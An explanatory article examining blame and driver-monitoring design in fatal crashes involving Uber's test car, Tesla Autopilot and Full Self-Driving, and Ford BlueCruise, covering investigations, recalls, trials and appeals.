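Uber settled with Herzberg's family soon after the crash and ended its testing in Arizona, according to Fortune (2019). Because of the settlement, no civil jury had to decide Uber's share of the responsibility.

The criminal case took more than five years. The prosecutor for Maricopa County, which includes Tempe, had a conflict of interest because his office had worked with Uber on what the law firm Jones Day (2019) describes as a public safety campaign. The case therefore went to Sheila Polk, the prosecutor in neighbouring Yavapai County. In a one-page letter to her Maricopa counterpart, Polk (2019) wrote that there was "no basis for criminal liability for the Uber corporation". She gave no reasons, so outsiders cannot tell whether she thought that the facts did not support a charge or that Arizona's criminal law could not hold a company liable for decisions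 like these.

With Uber out of the case, Maricopa County no longer had a conflict of interest, so Polk returned the file to the county to consider other charges. She also doubted that the collision video showed what a person in the driver's seat could have seen, and recommended an expert analysis. NTSB had similar doubts, and its investigators found the road considerably easier to see at night than it looks in the video. The dark footage made Herzberg seem to appear suddenly, so doubts about its accuracy hurt Vasquez's position more than they helped.

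Tempe police had already called the crash "entirely avoidable" (Insurance Journal, 2019). Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide on 15 September 2020. On 28 July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation (Newsday, 2023). *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, an article in the Arizona State Law Journal, explains that the offence was an "undesignated felony", which a court could reduce to a misdemeanour if she completed her probation.

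At the hearing, Vasquez's lawyer said that everybody involved was responsible, naming the state, Uber, Vasquez and Herzberg. Of these four, only Vasquez was convicted of a crime. The county attorney, Rachel Mitchell, said that Vasquez "was responsible for the operation of a vehicle on our city streets", according to 12News.

### Was Vasquez fully to blame?

The argument for blaming her entirely starts with her preparation, which was much better than an ordinary driver's. Uber's training lasted at least three weeks and included practice on a closed course with motorised dummies as pedestrians. She had driven the route 73 times in autonomous mode. The NTSB found no sign of fatigue, and she had been driving for only about 45 minutes. She knew she could lose her job for using a phone.

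Her distraction also differed from that of the gauge-watchers, whose competing tasks were part of the job. Vasquez was streaming a television show, which her employer had forbidden, and it was already playing when the car reached the public road. The NTSB calls her distraction "a typical effect of automation complacency". That helps explain why she felt safe enough to watch the show, but she was still responsible for choosing to do so.

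However, the claim that she had only one task is wrong. Uber expected her to watch the road and the system, hold her hands above the wheel and her foot above the brake, and report events on a tablet that drew her eyes from the road. These extra duties explain little about the crash itself, because she was not using the tablet, but they are better evidence of how Uber thought about the job. Streetsblog USA reports that the company acknowledged underestimating how difficult the job would be.

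Visual Expert, a site on human-factors analysis, argues that police ignored the well-documented loss of performance in people who supervise self-driving cars, and that NTSB contradicted its own analysis by naming Vasquez as the cause. NTSB does write that humans are "very poor" at monitoring automation, but that is consistent with finding that a particular operator lapsed badly. The criticism is stronger against the estimate of two to four seconds, which describes an attentive driver. Someone who has watched a car drive itself for 19 minutes may need longer to realise that it is not going to brake.

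*Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels* asks whether anyone could reasonably be expected to respond instantly in such a situation. On the recorded facts, this is a weak defence for Vasquez, who had only an instant to respond because she had spent the five seconds before it looking down. The question is a stronger objection to Uber's design, which relied on a human response in the last second and sounded no alert until 0.2 seconds before impact.

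The word "fully" is wrong because the crash could have been prevented in several other ways. If Volvo's simulation is roughly right, its factory braking would probably have saved Herzberg even while Vasquez watched her show. In Uber's own simulation, software from September 2018 would have started braking more than four seconds before the original impact. A colleague in the passenger seat might have noticed Herzberg. Uber controlled all of these safeguards, and none required Vasquez to do her job better.

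Uber had put many safeguards in place by December 2018, when it resumed testing in Pittsburgh at up to 25 mph. It had changed its radar frequency so that Volvo's braking could stay on, removed the one-second delay and restored the second operator. It limited operators to four hours a shift in the driver's seat; the old limit was ten hours of driving. A new camera system sounded a chime when an operator looked away for several seconds and sent a report to a supervisor. Some of these changes took engineering work that Uber could not have done quickly, but reviewing videos it already had would have taken only staff time.

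Vasquez deserved part of the blame, and an endangerment conviction with probation is a defensible penalty. The overall outcome is harder to defend, because the prosecution dealt with the failure the NTSB put first and left Uber's contributing failures to a private settlement. Some scholars call this pattern a "moral crumple zone", in which the nearest human takes the blame for a wider system's failure.

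## Tesla Autopilot: steering-wheel checks, the recall and the Key Largo verdict

Uber could film its operators, discipline them and put a colleague in the next seat. A carmaker can't do any of this with its customers, so the car itself has to keep a Level 2 driver watching the road. For years Tesla relied mainly on checking that the driver's hands were on the steering wheel.

Tesla's Autopilot combines Traffic-Aware Cruise Control, which controls the car's speed and its distance from the vehicle in front, with Autosteer, which keeps the car in its lane. Tesla also sells a more capable package, Full Self-Driving, which changes lanes and obeys traffic signals. Both are Level 2 systems, so the driver must supervise them constantly.

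### What a steering wheel can measure

When Autosteer is on, a motor steers the car, and a sensor measures any torque (twisting force) the driver adds to the wheel. The car treats that torque as a sign that the driver is supervising. If it detects none for long enough, it shows a message, then sounds a warning, and eventually slows down.

Torque is force multiplied by distance from the centre of the wheel. Suppose a driver lets one hand hang from the right side of a wheel with a radius of 19 cm, pulling down with 3 newtons, roughly the weight of a large apple. The torque is 3 × 0.19 = 0.57 newton-metres. If her other hand pulls down equally on the left side, the two torques cancel and the sensor reads zero. The numbers are invented, but this is how a careful driver with both hands on the wheel could get a warning while a driver with one hand on the wheel and a phone in the other would not.

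This measurement doesn't depend on where the driver is looking. It has the same weakness as the written log in Bainbridge's control room, which an operator could fill in without noticing the numbers. According to InsideEVs, drivers of older Teslas could even pass the check without holding the wheel, a problem that later models addressed.

The NTSB criticised Tesla's steering-wheel check after a crash near Williston, Florida, on 7 May 2016. A lorry turned left across a highway, and a Model S on Autopilot drove into the side of its trailer without braking, killing the car's driver, Joshua Brown. Autopilot had been on for 37 minutes of his trip, and the car had detected his hands on the wheel for 25 seconds of that time. In this case the sensor correctly registered that his hands were off the wheel, but Tesla had set the system to tolerate it. The NTSB attributed the crash to the lorry driver's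 failure to give way and to Brown's inattention, which it put down to overreliance on automation. It found that Autopilot's design had contributed by letting him disengage from driving for so long. It also called steering torque a poor substitute for measuring attention, because driving is a visual task, and asked carmakers to find a better way to measure it.

On 23 March 2018, Walter Huang's Model X was on Autopilot in Mountain View, California, when it steered out of its lane into the area between a motorway and an exit, sped up to about 71 mph and hit the end of a concrete barrier. The steering-wheel sensor had detected his hands for 34 of the last 60 seconds, but not for the final six. Huang had complained to his family that the car had veered towards the same barrier before, yet the NTSB concluded that he was probably distracted by a game on his phone. The NTSB named two causes, Autopilot's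 steering error and Huang's failure to respond, and listed Tesla's ineffective monitoring of drivers as a contributing factor.

### How NHTSA sorted 956 crashes

The NTSB can only make recommendations, but NHTSA, the road-safety regulator, can press a manufacturer to recall its cars. NHTSA opened an investigation in August 2021, after eleven incidents involving stationary emergency vehicles and Teslas with Autosteer on. By the end of August 2023 it had reviewed 956 crashes in which someone had initially alleged that Autopilot was in use, and it reported the results in *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024).

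| NHTSA's assessment | Crashes | Fatal crashes |
|---|---|---|
| Front of the Tesla struck something in its path | 211 | 13 |
| Tesla lost grip, for example on a wet road | 145 | 0 |
| Driver accidentally switched off Autosteer while cruise control stayed on | 111 | 0 |
| Another vehicle was at fault | 165 | 4 |
| Too little information to judge | 131 | 4 |
| Unrelated, or Autopilot not fully engaged | 81 | 7 |
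| Test version of Full Self-Driving in use | 75 | 1 |
| Other | 37 | 0 |
| Total | 956 | 29 |

NHTSA based its conclusions on the 467 crashes in the top three rows. All 13 fatal crashes among them were frontal collisions, and they killed 14 people.

Investigators could work out how long the hazard would have been visible to an attentive driver before 109 of the frontal collisions. It was visible for at least five seconds in 59 of them, including 19 where it was visible for ten seconds or more. It was visible for less than two seconds in only eight. In 82% of the 135 incidents where investigators examined the driver's response, the driver either did not brake or braked less than a second before the crash. In July 2023, for example, a Model Y in Warrenton, Virginia, drove into the side of a lorry turning across a rural highway, much as Brown's car had done seven years earlier. NHTSA judged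 that an attentive driver would have seen the lorry in time.

The drivers in these crashes had met Tesla's requirements for showing they were engaged. This is the most direct evidence against the wheel check, because drivers could pass it and still miss a hazard in plain view.

The 111 crashes that followed accidental switch-offs show another problem with using the wheel to check that a driver is present. She had to apply some force to pass the check, but too much force turned Autosteer off. Cruise control stayed on, so the car kept its speed while nobody steered it. Of the 55 such crashes that NHTSA studied in detail, 43 happened within five seconds of the switch-off. Other carmakers' systems paused when the driver steered and then resumed automatically, while Autopilot resisted her steering and then turned Autosteer off. NHTSA thought this could discourage drivers from taking part in the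 driving, even though the system needed them to be ready to steer.

NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024), which closed the investigation, describes a mismatch between the confidence Autopilot encouraged in drivers and the weak checks on how they used it. Autopilot was easy to switch on and steered firmly in many conditions, including some in which Tesla advised against using it. Any one of these features might have been acceptable with closer monitoring, but NHTSA concluded that the combination had led to "foreseeable misuse and avoidable crashes". It also called Tesla an outlier among makers of Level 2 systems.

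These numbers don't show how often Autopilot drivers are inattentive, because a driver who notices a stopped fire engine and brakes does not appear in a crash file. They also don't show whether Autopilot crashes more or less often than people driving without it. Tesla's published crash rates can't be used to make this comparison either, because the company mostly learns of crashes in which an airbag or similar device has fired, and airbags deploy in only 18% of the crashes that US police record. NHTSA therefore based its case on the circumstances of individual crashes rather than on crash rates. Those circumstances can show that a design let drivers stop paying attention, but not how much harm the design did overall.

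### The recall

In December 2023, Tesla agreed to recall 2,031,220 cars, nearly every Tesla in the United States with Autosteer. In its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23V-838* (2023), Tesla accepted that Autosteer's controls "may not be sufficient to prevent driver misuse", but wrote that it did not agree with NHTSA's analysis and was acting to resolve the investigation. Throughout the report, Tesla describes the driver as the operator of the car, responsible for its movement at all times.

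Tesla sent the remedy as a software update, so owners didn't have to take their cars to a garage. The update made visual alerts more prominent and Autosteer simpler to switch on and off. It also added checks when a driver engaged Autosteer, used it away from controlled-access highways, or approached traffic lights and stop signs. Drivers who repeatedly failed the checks would lose access to Autosteer.

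Tesla states in the same filing that Autosteer is designed for controlled-access highways, which have slip roads instead of junctions. The remedy places more demands on drivers who use Autosteer on other roads but does not stop them from using it there. Blocking Autosteer on those roads would have prevented some of the situations it handled badly, but it would also have taken away a feature that owners had paid for and used.

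NHTSA closed its investigation on 25 April 2024 and opened another the same day to find out whether the remedy worked. NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) lists 20 crashes in updated cars, none with reported injuries, and says the agency's preliminary tests had raised concerns. Part of the remedy took effect only if the owner opted in, and drivers could easily reverse it. This undermines its purpose, since the drivers who most need a stricter check are probably the least likely to choose one. The agency also wanted to know why Tesla had made other, apparently related changes outside the recall.

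The inquiry does not appear to have ended. By the end of 2025, Tesla had updated the software in 2,007,492 cars, or 98.8% of those recalled, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026). That is an excellent completion rate for a recall, but it does not show whether drivers now watch the road.

NHTSA opened a separate investigation into Full Self-Driving in 2024 and escalated it in March 2026, when it covered 3.2 million cars. According to Claims Journal's *Tesla Settles Lawsuit Over Deadly Crash Involving Full Self-Driving* (2026), the agency is concerned that the system may fail to detect when glare, fog or dust has impaired its cameras, or may warn the driver too late. Tesla executives said in April that the company had changed the cameras on older vehicles to address this.

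### George McGee's phone

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving his Model S through Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on when he dropped his phone. He bent down to look for it, and the car ran a stop sign and crossed a junction at about 62 mph. It hit a Chevrolet Tahoe parked on the shoulder and struck the two people standing beside it. Naibel Benavides Leon, a 22-year-old student who was out stargazing, died. Her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, was badly injured.

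Angulo and Benavides's family settled with McGee, then took Tesla to trial in Miami. The case, *Benavides v. Tesla*, ended in the first federal jury verdict on a fatal Autopilot crash.

Tesla argued that McGee alone had caused the crash. He was speeding and not looking, and he admitted that he had been wrong to let his phone distract him. His foot was also on the accelerator, which Tesla argued overrode Autopilot. When a Tesla driver presses the accelerator, the cruise control no longer controls the speed, and the car will not slow down for whatever is ahead. Tesla also argued that no Level 2 system could have prevented the crash.

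The override does not settle the case against Autopilot, though, because pressing the accelerator leaves Autosteer on. To a driver looking at the floor, a car that is still holding its lane may feel much like one that is still driving itself. McGee told the jury, "I trusted the technology too much." According to Condon (2025), in *Tesla lawyers ask judge to throw out $243 million verdict*, McGee believed the car would warn him and brake if it detected something ahead. If so, he had misunderstood which functions were working. Tesla's later recall filing listed drivers failing to notice that a feature is cancelled or off among the risks the recall was meant to address. McGee's testimony warrants some caution, however, because blaming the technology made his own conduct look better.

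### What the plaintiffs said was wrong with the car

Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* identifies two main claims about design: that Tesla should have restricted Autopilot to the roads it was made for, and that its system for keeping drivers attentive was inadequate.

The claim about roads seems the stronger of the two on these facts. A road with a stop sign and a crossing is not a controlled-access highway, yet McGee could use Autosteer there. If it had been unavailable, he would have been steering himself when the phone fell, which would have given him an immediate reason not to look at the floor. He might still have reached down, as people in ordinary cars do, and hit the Tahoe with no automation involved. The jury had to decide how much Autopilot had added to that risk.

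Better monitoring might not have helped as much. Bending down for a phone takes only seconds, and a torque check has to allow longer gaps than that to avoid constant warnings. A camera tracking McGee's eyes could have triggered a warning sooner, but at 62 mph a car travels about 28 metres per second, so even a three-second delay would have used up 83 metres. The plaintiffs' better argument on monitoring concerns McGee's earlier trips. Warnings whenever he looked away might have taught him not to rely on Autopilot, but the system checked only his hands.

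The plaintiffs also objected to the name "Autopilot", which they said showed Tesla's willingness to mislead people about a system that only assists the driver. They said other carmakers use terms such as "driver assist" to discourage overreliance. NHTSA had made a similar point in 2024, writing that the name may lead drivers to think the automation is more capable than it is. A name can shape what a buyer expects before she has driven the car, and the gauge-watching experiments suggest that early expectations are slow to change. But this does not show that the name made McGee look down, and it is impossible to separate how much of his trust came from the name, from Elon Musk's promises or from months of uneventful driving.

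Joel Smith, Tesla's lead lawyer at the trial, answered that the company tells drivers to keep their eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel, and that McGee chose to do neither. This is a serious argument, because the warnings were clear and McGee didn't need to understand the software to know that he should watch the road. But by 2019 Tesla had the NTSB's findings on Williston, where a driver had ignored similar warnings for most of a trip, so McGee's misuse was legally foreseeable.

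The plaintiffs also suggested that Tesla had hidden or lost video and data from the crash, which their side eventually recovered and used to reconstruct the moments before impact. Tesla said it had failed to produce the evidence earlier by mistake. After the trial, it argued that the allegation was irrelevant to the cause of the crash and had prejudiced the jury. This argument has some merit, because missing data does not make a car's design defective but can anger jurors. Marquette University Law School links the allegation to the size of the punitive award.

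### The arithmetic of the verdict

In August 2025 the jury found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. Under comparative fault, a jury divides responsibility into percentages, so Tesla had to pay only its share of the compensatory damages, which cover the victims' losses. That share was $19.5 million for Benavides's estate and $23.1 million for Angulo, which implies that the jury valued the full losses at about $59 million and $70 million.

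| | Whole loss (calculated) | McGee's 67% (calculated) | Tesla's 33% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benavides's estate | $59.1m | $39.6m | $19.5m |
| Dillon Angulo | $70.0m | $46.9m | $23.1m |
| Compensatory damages | $129.1m | $86.5m | $42.6m |
| Punitive damages | | | $200.0m |
| Tesla's total | | | $242.6m |

McGee does not owe the plaintiffs the amount in his column, because he had already settled with them and was not a defendant. The jury imposed punitive damages, which punish a defendant instead of compensating a victim, only on Tesla, so its percentages did not reduce them. They make up 82% of what Tesla owes. The $243 million reported in headlines therefore reflects the jury's view of Tesla's conduct more than the share of the crash it attributed to Autopilot.

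Benavides and Angulo were bystanders who had not agreed to anything or received any warnings. According to Marquette University Law School, a driver who was 67% at fault, as McGee was, would recover nothing from Tesla in most states. Most people killed in Autopilot crashes have been drivers, so the verdict is a weaker precedent for drivers' families than its size suggests.

The plaintiffs had offered to settle for $60 million, about a quarter of the eventual award, and Tesla had refused.

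### The February 2026 ruling and the appeal

Tesla asked the trial judge, Beth Bloom, to throw out the verdict, order a new trial or cut the damages. It argued that McGee deserved all the blame, that the Model S was not defective and that the verdict would discourage companies from introducing safety features. It said carmakers "do not insure the world against harms caused by reckless drivers." It also argued that there should be no punitive damages because it had not acted with the reckless disregard for human life that Florida law requires.

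In February 2026, Bloom denied Tesla's motion challenging the verdict. According to Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026), she wrote that the trial evidence "more than supports" the verdict and that Tesla had raised no new arguments. A judge ruling on such a motion asks whether a reasonable jury could have reached its conclusion, so her decision does not mean she would have divided the blame the same way.

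The case is now before the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for the region. *Tesla's $243M Crash Verdict Can't Stand, Biz Groups Say* (Kang, 2026) reports that business groups led by the US Chamber of Commerce support Tesla and warn that the verdict could stifle new products. An association of plaintiffs' lawyers replies that liability gives companies a reason to make products safer (Curley, 2026, *Plaintiffs Bar Says $243M Tesla Verdict Doesn't Hurt Innovation*). Both effects are plausible, and which is stronger depends on what the court decides Tesla did wrong. Other carmakers have reason to worry if Tesla is liable merely for selling driver assistance that a reckless person misused. But if Tesla is liable for letting drivers use a motorway feature on roads with junctions, other carmakers can avoid the problem by restricting where their systems work.

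The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia have asked the court to reverse the verdict. They have also made a narrower request, that the punitive damages be limited to three times the compensatory damages, according to 凤凰网's *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡* (2026), a Chinese article relaying a report by the American site Electrek. Three times Tesla's own share would be $127.8 million, which would reduce its total to $170.4 million. Three times the whole loss would be about $387 million, well above the $200 million award, so the limit would not reduce it. The result of that argument could therefore depend on whether the court multiplies Tesla's share or the whole loss.

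The plaintiffs filed their answer in September 2026. They argue that the jury had enough evidence to conclude that Tesla had misled McGee about Autopilot's safety and that defects in the car had led to the crash (Curley, 2026, *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*). In early November Tesla was still urging the court to vacate the verdict, arguing that McGee's recklessness, not a defect, caused the collision (Curley, 2026, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*). The court had not yet ruled.

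### Two settlements and a change of name

Tesla has settled other cases before trial. One concerned Genesis Giovanni Mendoza Martinez, 31, who died in February 2023 when his Model S hit a fire engine on a California motorway at 70 mph. Autopilot had been on for about 12 minutes. The lawsuit alleged that Tesla and Musk had misrepresented what Autopilot could do, and that Mendoza had believed he no longer needed to drive. Tesla denied fault and said he had ignored the warnings in the owner's manual and the car. The judge, Vince Chhabria, found the name Autopilot "plausibly misleading" and allowed the case to proceed towards trial, without finding that the name had misled Mendoza. Tesla settled in September 2026 on confidential terms, according to Carscoops' *Tesla Settles Potentially Costly Lawsuit Over Autopilot Death*.

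Earlier in 2026 Tesla settled with the daughter of Johna Story, 71, who was killed in a 2023 crash in Arizona. A Model Y using Full Self-Driving hit Story after she had stepped out of her car on a highway to help direct traffic around an earlier accident caused by sun glare. Her death prompted NHTSA's investigation into how the system performs in poor visibility. The terms of this settlement are also undisclosed.

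A company may settle without admitting fault to avoid the cost and unpredictability of a trial, especially after the Key Largo verdict. But settlements leave the public with little evidence that has been tested in court. If the Mendoza case had gone to trial, jurors would have had to decide whether Tesla's advertising caused a driver's overreliance. That question was harder to isolate in Key Largo because the driver's phone and the accelerator were also at issue.

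Tesla has renamed its more advanced package Full Self-Driving (Supervised), after regulators and car experts complained that the original name was misleading. The new name is more accurate but contradictory, since a car that fully drives itself should not need supervision. Drivers have to work out for themselves that "Supervised" is the part that describes their legal position.

### The house in Katy, Texas

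On the evening of 19 June 2026, a Tesla Model 3 left a residential street in Katy, near Houston, and crashed through the brick wall of a house, killing Martha Avila, 76, who was standing in the front room. The driver, Michael Butler, told police he had been using Tesla's automated driving, and local authorities said the system had been on. Four days after the crash, Condon (2026) reported that NHTSA was investigating a Tesla "using an automated driving feature". The crash seemed similar to earlier ones in Tesla's record.

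NTSB's *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (2026), a preliminary report released on 15 July, confirmed from the car's data that Butler had engaged Full Self-Driving (Supervised) but had overridden it before the crash by pressing the accelerator to 100%. The car was travelling at more than 70 mph on a street with a 30 mph limit. Ashok Elluswamy, Tesla's head of AI, had given much the same account on social media in June, when it was easy to dismiss as Tesla defending itself.

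It is not known why Butler pressed the pedal. He said he was making a food delivery, turned on Full Self-Driving while he changed the music and then passed out, according to Engadget's *NTSB investigators confirm Tesla driver overrode Full Self-Driving system in fatal crash* (2026). Authorities found no alcohol in his system. Nobody touched the brake in the final minutes before the crash. Prosecutors charged him with manslaughter in July, and Avila's family has sued Butler and Tesla for negligence.

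After a fatal Tesla crash near Houston in April 2021, local police said they believed nobody had been behind the wheel. Claims Journal's *Automated Steering ‘Not Available’ on Texas Road Where Tesla Crashed* (2021) reported that home security footage showed the owner getting into the driver's seat. The NTSB later examined the damaged steering wheel and the car's recorder, and found that both front seats had been occupied when the car crashed.

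Early accounts of a crash can be wrong. A driver may misremember or see an advantage in blaming the car, and police at the scene cannot read the car's data. NHTSA's table shows that in 81 of the 956 crashes attributed to Autopilot, the system proved irrelevant or was not fully on. WTOP News' *Fed probe suggests Tesla’s self-driving feature wasn’t to blame in crash* (2026), citing the agency's records, reports that NHTSA has opened 46 special investigations into Tesla crashes over the past decade. The agency opens an investigation when it suspects that automation played a part, before it knows whether it did, so that count may include crashes in which automation played none.

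The pedal data make it very unlikely that Full Self-Driving caused the acceleration towards Avila's house. They leave open, among other design questions, whether a system that has identified a 30 mph street should respond to a fully pressed accelerator for that long, and whether it should detect that a driver has lost consciousness, if that happened to Butler. Drivers sometimes need full power to get out of danger, so letting the car override the pedal would carry risks too. The NTSB has not yet determined a probable cause. Its final report is expected 12 to 24 months after the investigation began, according to Transport Topics' *NTSB Opens Probe Into Fatal Tesla Crash in Texas*.

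## Ford BlueCruise: a camera that counted distracted drivers as attentive

Ford's BlueCruise uses a camera to follow the driver's eyes, the obvious alternative to a steering-wheel check. Early in 2024, two Mustang Mach-Es in BlueCruise's hands-free mode hit stationary vehicles eight days apart, killing three people. Neither the cars nor their drivers braked. The NTSB found that Ford's monitoring system had rated both drivers as attentive for the last five seconds before impact.

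Hands-free mode works only on motorways that Ford has mapped and approved. A camera on top of the steering column films the driver's face, and software sorts her gaze into zones, such as the windscreen, the instruments and the centre screen. Only a gaze at the windscreen counts as looking at the road. If she looks anywhere else for five seconds straight, the car shows a message and sounds a chime, though if she is looking at the instruments, the chime comes three seconds after the message. If she still doesn't look back at the road, the warnings grow more urgent, and eventually the car slows to about 6 mph or stops. But a 0.2-second look at the road restarts the five-second count.

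### San Antonio, 24 February 2024

The first driver, a 44-year-old man, was going home to Houston on Interstate 10 at 9:48 p.m. and following directions on the centre screen to a charging station. He was travelling at about 75 mph, 5 mph over the limit. A Honda CR-V had stopped in the middle lane. The Ford hit it from behind and overturned it, killing its 56-year-old driver.

The weather was clear, and the road was dry, straight and lit. The Ford driver had a clear view of the Honda for 1,300 feet, or about 12 seconds at his speed, and at least some of the Honda's lights were probably on. A woman driving ahead of him had seen the Honda in time to change lanes, but he told police, "I saw a black thing, and that's about all." Police found no sign that he had been drinking. The NTSB could not establish why the Honda had stopped, but its driver's blood alcohol was about four times the level at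 which Texas law presumes intoxication.

Traffic was sparse, so he had little reason to expect a stopped car. The NTSB cites a laboratory study in which people watched brief clips of road scenes. When only 1% of the clips contained a hazard, viewers missed sudden, obvious hazards 57% of the time. A driver who glances up briefly on an empty motorway faces similar conditions.

The Ford recorded the driver's gaze five times a second for the last five seconds.

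| Seconds before impact | Where he looked | Length of look | Ford's five-second count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.0 to 3.6 | Centre screen | 1.4 s | Reaches at least 1.4 |
| 3.6 to 3.2 | Road | 0.4 s | Restarts |
| 3.2 to 1.6 | Centre screen | 1.6 s | Reaches 1.6 |
| 1.6 to 1.2 | Road | 0.4 s | Restarts |
| 1.2 to 0.2 | Centre screen | 1.0 s | Reaches 1.0 |
| 0.2 to 0 | Road | 0.2 s | Restarts |

He looked away for four of the five seconds, during which the car covered about 134 metres. No single look came near the limit, so he got no warning, and the system rated him attentive with medium to high confidence. A stricter limit on single looks would not have helped much. NHTSA's guidelines for in-car screens recommend keeping each glance away from the road to two seconds or less, and all three of his recorded looks at the screen were shorter.

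The count restarts too easily. In principle, a driver could repeatedly look down for 4.8 seconds and up for 0.2 and never get a warning, despite watching the road only 4% of the time.

This record is also better evidence of complacency than most crashes provide, because investigators could see where the driver looked as well as what he missed. He later told Ford that he "was definitely paying attention to the road".

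### What a stricter rule would have caught

Ford's system detected two longer lapses. It warned the driver 29 seconds before the crash and again 8 seconds before, when he was still about 270 metres from the Honda. He had ample distance to stop, since hard braking from 75 mph takes roughly 80 metres once the driver has reacted. But a brief look up cancelled the warning, and within three seconds he was looking at the screen again.

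Euro NCAP, which publishes safety ratings for new cars in Europe, sets tougher conditions for its top ratings. A car must warn the driver after three seconds of looking away, instead of five. It must also warn the driver when shorter looks away add up to 10 seconds within any 30-second period, and only a two-second look at the road resets the count. The San Antonio driver's last three looks at the road each lasted less than two seconds.

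The NTSB estimates that he looked away for 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds before the crash. It got this range by adding the four seconds in the table to the two long looks away that set off the warnings, each of which lasted at least five seconds and possibly eight. The estimate is a little too high because most of the first long look happened more than 30 seconds before the crash. He looked away for at least 10 of the last 30 seconds.

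Even so, he would have reached Euro NCAP's limit by the second warning, because both long looks fell within the 30 seconds before it. He would have stayed at or above the limit until impact, so the system would have kept treating him as distracted while he glanced up and down.

This assumes that he never looked at the road for two straight seconds between the first warning and the crash. Ford's system recorded individual looks only for the last five seconds, so he may have looked at the road for that long earlier, which would have restarted the count. The result for the three-second rule is firmer: it would have caught the second long look 10 to 13 seconds before impact, about when the Honda came into view.

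The 2022 Ford can't fairly be said to have failed this test, because the NTSB takes the rules from a version of the protocol dated October 2025. The rules do show what carmakers can now build. EU law has required distraction warnings in new models since 2024 and in all new cars since July 2026. The United States has no equivalent requirement. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American insurers' body, has rated partial automation since 2024, including how well it detects distraction. Both the institute and the magazine *Consumer Reports* rated BlueCruise favourably against its competitors.

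### Philadelphia, 3 March 2024

The second crash happened at 3:16 a.m. on Interstate 95. A Toyota Prius had broken down in the left lane, and the driver of a Hyundai Elantra had stopped behind it to help. A 23-year-old woman in a Mach-E hit the Elantra at 72 mph, in a work zone with a 45 mph limit, and pushed it into the Prius. The crash killed both men, the Prius driver as he stood beside the Elantra and the Elantra driver as he was getting out.

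The stretch had street lamps, but little light fell on the point of impact. A car ahead of the Ford had swerved around the stopped vehicles and then crashed. It may have blocked the Ford driver's view until late. With nothing in the way, she could have seen the Elantra for about five seconds before the impact at her speed, or nearly eight at the speed limit.

The NTSB estimates that her blood alcohol was 0.14 to 0.19 g/dL, about twice Pennsylvania's 0.08 limit, and tests also found cannabis. Ford designed the camera system to detect distraction, and it does not check for drowsiness or drunkenness. In 2021 Congress ordered regulators to issue a rule by November 2024 requiring technology against drunk driving in all new cars, but they missed the deadline.

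Twenty-six seconds before the crash, the monitoring system warned the driver for looking away. Throughout the last five seconds, it classed her gaze as on the windscreen and rated her attentive with high confidence. But the camera saved a single photograph, taken two seconds before impact, that shows her facing forward with her eyes open and holding a dark rectangular object in her left hand at the top of the steering wheel.

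Investigators suspected that the driver had been looking at a phone, and in November 2024 they tested this in a parked Mach-E at a Ford site in Michigan. They matched the seat, wheel and driver's posture to the photograph. A volunteer looked at several targets while the investigators read the system's classification from a screen. The system nearly always classed his gaze correctly as off the road when he looked at a marker on top of the wheel or at markers just below the windscreen. But it classed his gaze as on the windscreen when he looked at a phone held above the wheel, upright or sideways.

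The camera faces the driver from the steering column, so it cannot film an object between the top of the wheel and the windscreen. The software detects only which way the eyes point, and someone reading a phone held there is looking in almost the same direction as someone watching the road. The test was small, with one volunteer three inches taller than the driver, but it shows that the blind spot exists.

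It is less certain what she was doing with the phone. Records show no call or text at the time of the crash, and the NTSB could not examine the phone for other activity. The agency infers that she held it there to avoid warnings. That is possible, but it is also a comfortable place to hold a phone with both arms resting on the wheel.

### Why neither car braked

BlueCruise's cruise control slows for a vehicle that its sensors have registered as moving. Ford programmed it to ignore, at speeds above 65 mph, any vehicle that has been stationary since the sensors first detected it. At long range the sensors can mistake a sign or a bridge for a stopped car, and Ford was worried that this would cause sudden braking in fast traffic. Uber had held back its test car's braking for a similar reason. The owner's manual warns that cruise control is not a collision-avoidance system, but doesn't mention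 the 65 mph threshold.

Automatic emergency braking, the backup to the driver, was on in both cars, but it acts only when the camera and radar together detect an obstacle with high confidence. In Philadelphia they first detected the stationary Elantra 0.4 seconds before impact, at the lowest confidence level. Ford told investigators that it would not expect current camera-and-radar systems to brake for a stationary vehicle at night and at motorway speed. The drivers' attention was therefore the only protection against this hazard, and probably neither driver knew this.

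American ratings agencies had tested emergency braking against a stopped car at no more than 25 mph, and Euro NCAP at up to about 50 mph. A rule NHTSA issued in 2024 requires most new cars, by September 2029, to avoid hitting a stopped vehicle at up to 62 mph and at least start braking at up to 90 mph. The NTSB calculates that a car traveling at 74 mph would hit the stopped vehicle at about 39 mph if it began braking at the distance needed to stop from 62 mph. According to a study the NTSB cites, the risk of serious or fatal injury is less than 1% at 39 mph, compared with 76% at 74 mph.

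The NTSB also criticised what Ford let drivers do while BlueCruise was on:

- They could switch off automatic emergency braking.
- They could leave off the feature that adjusts cruising speed to the speed limit, or set it to allow 20 mph over the limit.
- They could use hands-free mode in work zones with reduced limits.

In the version of BlueCruise that requires hands on the wheel, they could cruise at up to 113 mph.

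Not all of these settings mattered in the crashes, but the speed setting did in Philadelphia. The NTSB concluded that the speed-limit feature must have been off, because 72 mph was more than 20 over the posted 45. That is not certain, because the car did not record whether the feature was on or which limit it was using. The car's map still gave the limit as 55, so if the camera had missed the temporary signs, the feature would have allowed up to 75. The NTSB argues that the signs were clear and that the camera's reading overrides the map. Requiring the feature would not have been enough anyway, because its 20 mph allowance would still have let the Ford enter the work zone at 65.

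### The probable causes and the replies

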